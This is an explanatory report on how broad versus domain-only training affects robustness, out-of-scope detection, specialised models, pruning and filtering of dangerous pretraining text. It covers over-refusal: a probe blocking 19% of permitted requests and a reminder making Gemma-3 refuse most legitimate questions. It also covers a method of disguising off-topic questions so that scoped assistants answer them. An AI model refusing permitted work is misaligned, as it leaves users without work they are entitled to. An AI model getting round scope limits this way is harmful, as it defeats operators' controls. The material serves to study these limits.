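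Narrowing did no harm when the training data still covered the kind of change in the test images. The photograph-only model was as robust as the others on new kinds of photograph, such as objects against unusual backgrounds. Photographs also helped a little with renditions, since models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from training on those styles.

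Training on varied styles can still help a model with a style missing from its training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets of similar size and tested them on sketches. A model trained almost entirely on photographs was right 19.5% of the time. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Accuracy was 44.3% when the data also included sketches of the tested objects, so variety alone gave a little over two-fifths of the gain achieved with sketches included. Variety didn't help with very crude doodles, which have little in common with the other styles.

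Adding a few sketches to the training data did not always help. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some objects to the photographs and tested the model on sketches of other objects, accuracy was 19.2%, no better than without sketches. The model had probably learned that a sketch always shows one of the objects it had seen sketched in training. Accuracy rose to 27.1% when the training sketches showed only objects that were not possible answers in the test. The hospital could have the same problem if the few children's prescriptions it added were all for antibiotics.

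### Is broader data always better?

A model trained on a mix of data sources can be less robust than one trained on the best of those sources alone. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public collections of images and captions. No collection was best for every distribution shift. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on objects in unusual positions.

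When Nguyen and colleagues combined 7.5 million images from Flickr with 7.5 million from a general web collection, the model's effective robustness was between those of models trained on each source alone. Using all 30 million available images gave the same result. A developer who knows which shift to expect may therefore do better with one well-chosen source. But the mixture was more robust than the worse source, so it is a sensible choice when the shift is unknown. Lower effective robustness than the better source isn't necessarily negative transfer, because a larger dataset can raise accuracy on both familiar and shifted inputs even as effective robustness falls.

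Broad training data may matter less if the developer fine-tunes the model on the target domain anyway. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, studied models that identify 182 animal species in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. They pretrained each model on other images, fine-tuned it on about 130,000 wildlife pictures, and tested it on pictures from cameras in new locations.

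The number of pretraining images mattered most. As few as 25,000 made the models noticeably more robust, but 5,000 made almost no difference. Cutting the number of classes to a quarter had no effect if each class had four times as many images. The subject of the images hardly mattered either. Pretraining on 600 kinds of inanimate object gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on 400 kinds of animal, even though the task was to identify animals.

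This evidence weakens the case for variety, but it also weakens the case for domain-only training. The models trained only on wildlife pictures were the least robust, and even pretraining on computer-generated fractals produced more robust models. This suggests that general pretraining could make the hospital's medication model more robust even if the general text contains little about drugs. However, the benefit depends on the task, and Ramanujan and colleagues note that it doesn't appear on some other datasets.

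The finding about quantity seems to conflict with the work on CLIP, where the amount of data made no difference to effective robustness. The results probably differ because the CLIP models were tested without fine-tuning. They could learn about the target domain only from the pretraining data, whereas the wildlife models learned about it during fine-tuning.

### Do language models and robots show the same pattern?

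Pretraining data also seems to be the main influence on how language models generalise. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 saved versions of language models. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, on general text and on tests such as common-sense questions. Changing the pretraining data substantially changed the relationship between the two losses. Changing the model's size or switching between two very different designs had little or no effect. But all the datasets were broad collections of text, so the experiment doesn't show how much robustness a model would lose if it were trained on a narrow one.

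Robots provide a more direct test. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that controls household robots as they put away dishes, clear up laundry and make beds. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same, and tested them in mock homes that were not in the training data. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves.

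Both of those versions had also learned from outside data, including recordings of other robots. A version trained only on data from the test homes did significantly worse in those same homes. In this case, domain-only training lost even without a shift. Removing just the web images and text from the full training data made no significant difference to the ordinary chores, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. A developer who had tested only the chores might have thrown the web data away. (The chore tests were small, with ten trials per task.)

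Combining robot data carelessly can still lead models to learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds this in models trained on large robot datasets, which often consist of separate collections that each have little variety. The chest X-ray models also learned shortcuts when researchers combined data from two hospitals.

A shortcut can also make a model look competent during training. For *LangForce* (2026), researchers trained a robot model on camera images without task instructions. Its training error was 0.13, not far from the 0.08 of a model that received instructions, presumably because it could often infer the task from the scene. The model trained without instructions almost never succeeded in unfamiliar simulated scenes.

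### Can a model detect that an input is unfamiliar?

A model that handles unfamiliar inputs badly could still be safe if it recognised them and abstained, for example by passing the question to a pharmacist. Most detectors give each input a score, usually based on the model's confidence in its best answer or on how far the model's internal representation of the input lies from those of its training examples. The model abstains when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also turns away more ordinary ones.

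Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures whether an input is unfamiliar. Confidence is low when none of the answers the model has learned clearly fits best, which also happens with a blurry picture of something ordinary. Confidence can be high for something completely new if it shares the features that distinguish one known class from another.

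Distance-based detectors have a different weakness, which is that they can miss an unfamiliar input if the network represents it much like a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector separated the dogs from familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling cats from dogs had never helped the network with its task, so training put little pressure on it to learn the difference. Similarly, a model trained only on adults' prescriptions may represent a toddler as a very light adult.

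Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes also had the problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the networks' representations of familiar and unfamiliar images, and even this classifier could not separate them cleanly on the harder test sets. The features that were best for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for detecting others, so a developer can't tune a detector properly without knowing which kinds it will encounter. Detectors can still work reasonably well when the inputs are very different from the training data.

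Another approach has the model list enough possible answers to include the right one at a chosen average rate. A system can then abstain when the list is too long to be useful. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tests this on six image-text models with different pretraining data. On sketches, the lists included the right answer 84 to 87% of the time, which was below the chosen rate. For the worst class of object, they never included it. Broad pretraining didn't prevent this failure, which was similar for all six models.

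A model can do badly on some kinds of input even without a shift in the data. On ordinary photographs of cars, CLIP's lists included the right answer 90% of the time overall but only 18% of the time for the type of car it handled worst. A hospital with a similar system could meet its overall target even if one drug was missing from nearly every list that should have included it.

### Can a developer keep a language model within its domain?

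Developers usually restrict a language model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question and tells the model what to answer. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared this with three kinds of training. In one experiment, they allowed a 7-billion-parameter model to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles. They used mathematics and programming as examples of what to refuse, then tested the model on other kinds of off-topic requests.

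Fine-tuning trained the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to the off-topic examples. "Circuit breakers" changed the model's internal representations of those examples so much that it could no longer answer them normally. The last method left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to determine whether to block the request.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Mathematics and programming refused | Other off-topic requests refused |
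|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning worked very well on off-topic requests like those in training, but did worse than the system prompt alone on other kinds. Results varied a lot between tasks. The refusal examples were themselves narrow, and the model didn't learn a general rule from them. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked much better with more varied examples. The probe caught most of the unfamiliar requests but blocked nearly a fifth of the permitted ones. When they reversed the experiment and permitted only mathematics and programming, the probe caught 93% and wrongly blocked 4%.

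Users may also disguise an off-topic question. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to set up 21 assistants, including one for medical appointments, and asked them 3,351 general-knowledge questions. They then rewrote each question to look as if it belonged to the assistant's job. Llama-3.3 70B, an open model, refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions and 63% of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of each kind, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 99%.

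The best 2025 models could therefore stay within a stated scope most of the time, although Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer off-topic questions by disguising them further. A model that had answered one disguised question became more likely to answer the next. For the weaker models, a reminder after each question to focus on the system prompt often helped. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85%, with little effect on permitted questions, but it made Gemma-3 27B refuse most of the questions it was supposed to answer.

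These failures don't prove that the models couldn't recognise an off-topic question. The questions were harmless, and a model trained to be helpful may answer a harmless question even when it can tell that the question is off-topic. The probe's results fit this explanation, since it found information in the model's internal state that the model's replies often didn't reflect.

### Does handling a shift matter more than detecting it?

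For the hospital, detecting a shift matters more when a pharmacist can take over. An unfamiliar question does harm only if the model gets it wrong and nothing stops the answer:

uncaught errors = error rate × share of errors that the detector misses

The photograph-only CLIP model misclassified 82% of renditions, and the model trained on the random web sample misclassified 60%. A detector that caught just over a quarter of the narrow model's errors would reduce its uncaught errors to the broad model's level. Even a mediocre detector can make up for a large loss of robustness, though the pharmacist would get more questions.

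The two failures are separate in the calculation, but they can have the same cause. A model that hasn't learned how children differ from adults will get a child's dose wrong and also fail to flag the question. Detectors work best on inputs far from the target domain, such as a request for a poem, where a bad answer usually does little harm. They are least reliable on inputs that resemble familiar ones, and in a hospital these are the dangerous ones. For these inputs, handling matters more than detection, so if the hospital expects questions about children, it should include children's cases in the training data. Handling also matters more when abstaining is dangerous, as it would be for a robot carrying something hot.

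Broad training probably also makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. The probe that caught 91% of new off-topic requests used the internal state of a general language model, while the network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave little sign that dogs were unfamiliar. The comparison is loose, because the probe had also been trained on examples of off-topic requests. Still, it suggests that a general model with a good detector will handle unfamiliar questions more safely than a model trained only on text about drugs. However, the general model would keep any dangerous knowledge from pretraining, and a detector protects against that only as long as nobody bypasses it.

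## Can a model trained only on its own field match a general one there?

A small model trained only on its own field can match a general one there if the field has plenty of text. Most of the evidence suggests that large language models trained this way do not match general ones, and several specialised models that researchers tested in 2026 did worse. One possible reason is that a field's skills build on simpler skills, and the examples that teach those simpler skills may come from outside the field. Michaud and colleagues tested this idea on an artificial task, where they could control which skills built on which.

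### Why might a narrow task need broader data?

In a parity task, the answer is 1 if a chosen set of bits in a string, each 0 or 1, contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number. A network is given the whole string and the right answer, and has to work out which bits were chosen.

In the compositional version, the string begins with control bits that select which sets to count. Suppose there are three control bits and nine task bits, and the sets are the first three task bits, the middle three and the last three:

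- In 100 101 110 010, only the first control bit is on, so only the set 101 counts. It contains two ones, so the answer is 0.
- In 111 101 110 010, all three control bits are on, so all nine task bits count. They contain five ones, so the answer is 1.

A network that has learned the simple tasks can use their answers as a shortcut on the combined one. The three sets have parities of 0, 0 and 1, so the parity of all nine bits is the parity of those three results, which is 1.

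Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four sets of four bits, so the combined task was a parity over 16 bits. They trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them within about 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Only one in five examples in the mix came from the combined task, so the successful networks saw far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

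Parity is hard to learn directly because a rule that counts 15 of the right 16 bits is correct only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Training normally improves a network by small steps, but here almost no small step helps, so learning becomes close to a blind search. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The simple tasks replace the larger search with four of the smaller ones, after which the network only has to combine the four results.

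The effect of depth supports this explanation. The networks above had two hidden layers, so the first could compute the four short parities and the second could combine them. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combined task, or 16 of 40 when the layer was widened to give them as many weights as the deeper networks. They also learned much more slowly. But they still did better than the networks that trained on the combined task alone, so the simple tasks must also have helped in some way that doesn't require a later layer to combine results. Michaud and colleagues note this but don't explain it.

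They also describe the task as "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks have such strong effects. Most real tasks probably don't, because they usually reward partial progress. A model that knows half of warfarin's interactions will answer about half of the questions about them correctly, and can improve from there.

The outside data in this experiment was also very well chosen, since each simple task was a component of the combined one. The result is therefore better evidence for teaching a model the prerequisites of its field than for training it on everything. The hospital could add arithmetic and unit conversion to its drug texts without adding the whole web, but nobody has a full list of what a model needs to know before it can answer a medication question.

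### Can a developer cut a narrow model out of a general one?

If a skill does require broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then prune it, removing the parts that aren't needed in the target domain. Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether this is the case, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then tried to remove the networks' ability to do one family while keeping their ability to do the other.

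The skills were often entangled. Michaud and colleagues pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task to 98% accuracy with a little retraining. A little retraining could often restore part of the unwanted task too. The results varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some, pruning removed the unwanted task permanently.

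An extra stage of training before pruning worked better. In this stage, the networks trained only on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. Pruning could then remove more neurons, and retraining no longer recovered the unwanted task at any level of pruning. This is encouraging for tamper resistance, but the networks were tiny and the two families of tasks had nothing in common. It would be harder to separate subjects that overlap, such as nerve agents and Alzheimer's drugs.

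Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch, first on handwritten digits. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. The general network recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy and had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each. Pruning it gave small networks that reached the target with less training data than the other two methods. Distilled networks and networks trained from scratch could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while pruned ones could be smaller.

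For language models, the narrow task was to predict Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and then trained what was left on Python files. For comparison, they trained networks of nine sizes from scratch and distilled others from a model with eight billion weights. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models predicted Python best. Pruning removed half of one model's neurons and a fifth of the width of its internal representation, but after 5,365 steps of retraining, the pruned model matched the original's loss of about 1.3.

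However, after retraining, it hardly mattered which parts they had removed. Choosing the parts carefully gave a better model at first, but a model that had lost the same number at random reached a loss of 1.301 in the same number of steps. Pruning therefore seems to work here because the smaller model starts from broadly trained weights, not because the method finds the neurons for Python. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for that broad training, so pruning saves compute only for a developer who already has a general model.

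These results provide little evidence about whether the pruned models are safer. Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python models outside their narrow tasks, so a model pruned for Python might still answer questions about chemistry. The parity networks give some reason to expect leftover abilities like this.

It is also unclear whether strong narrow models are possible. If a general model is a collection of separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to extract the ones a field needs, but if its abilities come from a single general method of reasoning, an equally strong narrow model may be hard to build. The success of random pruning doesn't settle this, since separate skills can be spread over the same neurons.

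### When did domain-only training win?

The best-known success for domain-only training is PubMedBERT, a biomedical model that Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. It follows the design of BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words. It has about 100 million weights, which is small by today's standards, and people use such models to label text rather than to write it. PubMedBERT learned only from 14 million abstracts of biomedical papers, about 3.2 billion words.

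The researchers fine-tuned PubMedBERT and several other models on 13 biomedical datasets, for tasks such as finding the names of diseases or deciding whether two drugs interact. The original BERT, trained on Wikipedia and books, averaged 76.1. RoBERTa, trained on ten times as much general text, averaged 76.5. BioBERT, which started from BERT and continued training on biomedical papers, averaged 80.3, and PubMedBERT averaged 81.2.

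Part of PubMedBERT's advantage was its vocabulary. A language model breaks text into pieces from a fixed list, and a list based on general text splits "naloxone" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven. PubMedBERT's list came from biomedical text and includes both words whole. To separate this from the effect of the training data, Gu and colleagues gave another model the biomedical vocabulary and trained it on general text, then on biomedical text. It scored 80.0 with the same total computing. They concluded that general pretraining gave no advantage.

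That conclusion is sound, but the paper's stronger claim, that mixing in general text makes a model worse, has less support. The gap between 80.0 and 81.2 comes almost entirely from three small test sets, two with a total of 640 questions and one with 20 pairs of sentences. On the other ten datasets, the two models scored about the same. The fairest interpretation is that Wikipedia had nothing to add for these tasks when a small model already had billions of words from its own field.

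Three years later, Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained its own model on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion weights and a dataset of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. (A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of one.) The model clearly beat the general models of the time on financial tasks and roughly matched them on general ones. Wu and colleagues interpreted earlier results as showing that general models could not replace specialised ones. But nearly half of BloombergGPT's data was general, so its success is evidence for adding field data to a general model, not for training on field data alone.

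BloombergGPT's lead was also expensive to maintain, because a specialised model has to keep up with new general models as well as with its own field. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open alternative, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million and warns that such a model can quickly become outdated as markets change.

### Which outside data does a field need?

Some kinds of general text may matter much more than others, but the work on PubMedBERT and BloombergGPT doesn't separate them. To measure what each kind contributes, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, grouped the 22 sources in the Pile, a public collection of text, into nine kinds. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on everything, and nine more that each lacked one kind. They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of general questions and tested it on 27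 other sets of questions from various fields.

| Text removed | Share of the data | Change on biomedical questions | Change on academic questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| General web pages (Common Crawl) | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| Other academic text | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

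Removing the biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions most, but removing general web pages lowered them nearly as much. For academic questions, the web pages mattered far more than the academic text, and scores were slightly higher without the academic text. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its value. Books made up 7% of the data and code 19%, yet removing the books lowered average scores much more than removing the code.

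Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that they include plenty of academic material. If so, some of the benefit of general data comes from the field data it contains. A developer who keeps only sources labelled with a field's name may throw away much of what has been written about that field. For the hospital, the discarded text would include patient leaflets, nursing forums and news reports about drug recalls.

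The small differences in the table are weak evidence because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. Removing social media text, only about 1% of the data, raised or lowered scores on some kinds of question by more than three points. The large losses from removing web pages are more convincing because they appeared on every kind of question. The experiment also removed only one source at a time, whereas domain-only training removes all but one.

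### Do specialised language models still beat general ones?

In most of the comparisons from 2026, specialised models did not match general ones. *ELBench* (2026) tested models on educational tasks, including two that developers had built for education by further training a large general model. These two finished in the middle on basic education and at the bottom on the more advanced half of the test. Within months of their release, general models had reached or passed their scores through ordinary updates. *ELBench* suggests that much teaching material is public, so a stronger general model may already have learned most of what specialisation was meant to add.

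*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap in reasoning about real scientific experiments. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, while 24 general ones averaged 37.3%. The best specialised model scored 29.0%, higher than some mid-range general models. The comparison didn't control for model size or training methods, so the specialised models may have scored lower because they were weaker to begin with.

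The comparison is cleaner in medicine, where *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B against UltraMedical, a version of the same model fine-tuned on medicine. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. An analysis of the models' components indicated that fine-tuning had made UltraMedical rely too heavily on certain components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising its knowledge. One model can't show that medical fine-tuning fails in general, but a hospital would want to avoid overconfidence about drug names.

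Specialisation can still help a small model with a narrow job. *LitBench* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model with a billion weights for tasks on research papers. The copy tuned on a niche, applications of AI in biology, did better on papers from that niche than copies tuned on biology or AI as a whole. A copy tuned on the same amount of material from unrelated fields also did worse than one tuned on the right field. All the copies had the same broad pretraining, so the result supports narrow fine-tuning rather than training only on one field.

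A specialised model also has to be worth the effort of building it. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) finds that a general model with ordinary fine-tuning is often good enough for the work done by ConfliBERT, a model for text about political conflict. The paper defends ConfliBERT as a shared resource for researchers, but advises those in neighbouring subjects to fine-tune a general model instead of building their own specialised one.

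Hardly any of this recent work tests domain-only training directly. One exception, *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a model trained only on 60,000 artificial examples of an engineering calculation for shafts. The researchers did not compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, and they say it is an open question which would do better. They also tested it only on examples from the generator that produced its training data, so its scores may not carry over to questions engineers would write.

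### What happens when a general model gets the field's data?

In November 2026, a general model did better than every open protein model in a test by Xinming Tu, even though proteins should be a favourable field for specialised models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn only from these strings. Public databases hold enormous numbers of them, but ordinary text contains very few.

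Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested models on 668 proteins from bacteria and similar microbes. The proteins belong to 167 families of unknown function, each with at most three papers about it, so a model could not have learned much about them from text. Tu gave each model the start of a protein, asked for the next amino acids, and scored only the first. He then repeated the test with the protein's amino acids in random order. The difference between the two accuracies measures how much the model knows about the order of amino acids in real proteins, beyond knowing which ones are common.

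| Model | Type | Real accuracy minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein only | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein only | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |

Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. ESM-2, a well-known protein model, normally uses the amino acids on both sides of a gap. Even with that advantage, it reached only 34.6 points.

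Tu infers from the pattern of results that Claude succeeded because it was trained on protein sequences. The latest Claude models did better on families with more known members, just as protein models do, and they did well even on families with no papers about them. They could also predict 56 proteins that had no close known relatives and became public only after the models' training had ended. This means they had learned something general about proteins and were not just repeating memorized sequences.

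The result doesn't show that learning from text helps a model understand proteins. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are also very capable general models, and they scored close to zero, as did all seven open-weight models in the test. Claude most likely scored higher because it was trained on protein data. Whether its general training also helped is unknown, because there was no protein-only model of the same size, trained on the same sequences, to compare it with. ProGen3-3B has three billion weights, and Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably much larger.

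Research on protein structure also suggests that general models depend on field-specific data. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) reports that general coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well with access to databases of known sequences and structures, but much less accurately without that access. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues that general models' recent success in this area comes from the biological data in their training.

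A general model can also use specialised models instead of replacing them. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a test in which Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude did this by running existing protein-design models and choosing among their outputs. This looks a little like Drexler's collection of services, but with a general agent in charge. The narrowness of each protein model does little to limit what the whole system can do.

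### What decides the outcome?

A larger model needs more field text. PubMedBERT had about 32 words of biomedical text per weight. At that ratio, a model with 1.3 billion weights would need about 42 billion words, but Gu and colleagues had 16.8 billion even after adding full-length papers to their abstracts. The ratio is a rough guide, but it suggests why domain-only training could work for a model of PubMedBERT's size and stop working for larger ones. The mixing threshold from learning theory is consistent with this, since a more complex model usually needs more target data before outside data stops being useful.

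*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Apple that compared a single general model with a set of 16 specialists. The researchers sorted a large web dataset into 16 subjects, one per specialist, and gave the single model and the set the same total amount of training. With 1.3 billion weights, specialists trained only on their own subject did much worse than the general model. Specialists that first shared a stage of broad training matched or beat it, depending on how long that stage lasted. With 125 million weights, not much more than PubMedBERT has, the specialists did better with no shared stage.

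The equal budget put the larger specialists at a disadvantage. In the longest of these runs, the general model trained on 360 billion tokens, while each domain-only specialist trained on a sixteenth of that, or 22.5 billion. The comparison is fair for a company that needs all 16 specialists. It doesn't show how a single specialist would do with 360 billion tokens from its own field, though few fields could supply that much.

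Seto and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that shows why small models can gain from narrowing. They had a very small network memorise two phone books of 80,000 made-up entries each. When the books had no entries in common, a network trained on both throughout remembered almost nothing, because together they exceeded its capacity. It did best when it trained on both books for 20 to 40% of the time and then specialised in one. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. Outside data uses up some of a model's capacity, which harms a small model seriously but a large one only slightly.

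The best specialists of 1.3 billion weights therefore combined broad training with training on their own field. In a larger run, Seto and colleagues spent slightly less than half of the training budget on broad data and the rest on separate subjects. On five specialised kinds of text, including court opinions and biomedical papers, these models had 9.3% lower perplexity on average than the general model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Larger models needed more broad training before specialising was worthwhile.

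Tasks differ in how much their skills build on one another. This is harder to measure, but it probably explains why narrow models do well at some jobs and badly at others. Finding drug names in a patient's notes depends mostly on having seen a lot of them. Advising on a dose for a frail patient with failing kidneys also takes arithmetic, an understanding of the question and some knowledge of how the body clears a drug. Biomedical abstracts explain little of this because they are written for readers who already know most of it. The hospital could reasonably train a small domain-only model for the first job. For the second, it would do better to start from a broadly trained model and add its own data.

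## Does removing dangerous text from pretraining remove the dangerous ability?

Filtering can keep a language model from learning specialised facts, and in published experiments it has done little measurable harm to the model's other abilities. It is less effective against skills that rest on general knowledge, and a filtered model can still use dangerous facts that someone gives it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than those people use today, so the main dispute is whether more capable models will infer the facts that were filtered out.

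Filtering would let the hospital keep the advantages of a broadly trained model while leaving the web's material on poisons and nerve agents out of the training data.

### How does a filter choose what to remove?

A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to check. Developers can instead run a quick test on every document and a more careful one on those it flags. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes such a filter in detail. Its forget domain was biology related to biological weapons. To avoid handling truly dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a stand-in made up of related facts that experts consider fairly harmless.

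In the first stage, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents about the forget domain, then searched every pretraining document for those terms. They kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of the terms and flagged the rest.

Keyword matching doesn't account for context. A list aimed at nerve agents would probably include the enzyme they block, so it would also flag a leaflet about Alzheimer's drugs. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples. It scores how likely each flagged document is to belong to the forget domain, and the developer removes every document above a chosen threshold. In this case, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main language model.

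Lowering a filter's threshold catches more dangerous documents but also discards more useful ones. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous. Because dangerous documents are rare, precision can be very low even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose 10,000 documents out of 100 million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It would remove 9,500 dangerous documents and about a million harmless ones, and miss 500 dangerous ones. If a keyword check first let through 92% of the harmless documents, the classifier would wrongly remove only about 80,000, but any dangerous document without the keywords would also get through.

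In the data for the final stage of training, the keyword list flagged 9.4% of documents. The classifier cleared nearly half of these, which reduced the share removed to 5.0%.

A classifier that does well in tests can also perform badly in use. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison by Anthropic researchers of six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored most of them by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest at 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

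Claude was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second stage after the small classifier. A language model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect a distribution shift, because they had tested the classifiers on documents written by language models, which differ from real pretraining documents. They ultimately used the small classifier alone.

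### How much knowledge does filtering remove?

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For their two main filtered models, they filtered the pretraining data with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. These two models differed only in the final stage of training, which used a smaller set of selected text. For one, they filtered this text with the keyword list again, and for the other they added the classifier. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

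O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. But always choosing the longest option gets 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

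The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breakers, which disrupt a finished model's internal representations, lowered those scores slightly more. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in common sense, reading or subjects outside biology.

This result is much better than the one Longpre and colleagues got when they removed all the biomedical papers from a dataset, which cut scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 points. A filter that targets a narrow part of a field leaves most of the field's text in place. For the model trained on data filtered with the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the removed text with scientific documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science in the data about the same.

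There are two reasons to be cautious about how little the filter seemed to harm the models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. The models were also fairly weak. The researchers aimed for only about 50% on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, not far above the score from always picking the longest answer. A weak model knows little advanced biology, so filtering can take less away from it than from a strong one.

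Besides filtering, the researchers tried teaching the model false information about the forget domain, using documents that Claude had rewritten to be wrong. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text made the models better at spotting likely answers.

### Why did Anthropic's filter reduce accuracy by "33%"?

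Chen and colleagues also trained models from scratch, in pairs with and without filtering. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because they count only the accuracy above guessing:

score = (accuracy with filter − guessing) / (accuracy without filter − guessing)

score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

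A score of 1 means the filter changed nothing, and 0 means it reduced the model to guessing. The filtered model scored two-thirds.

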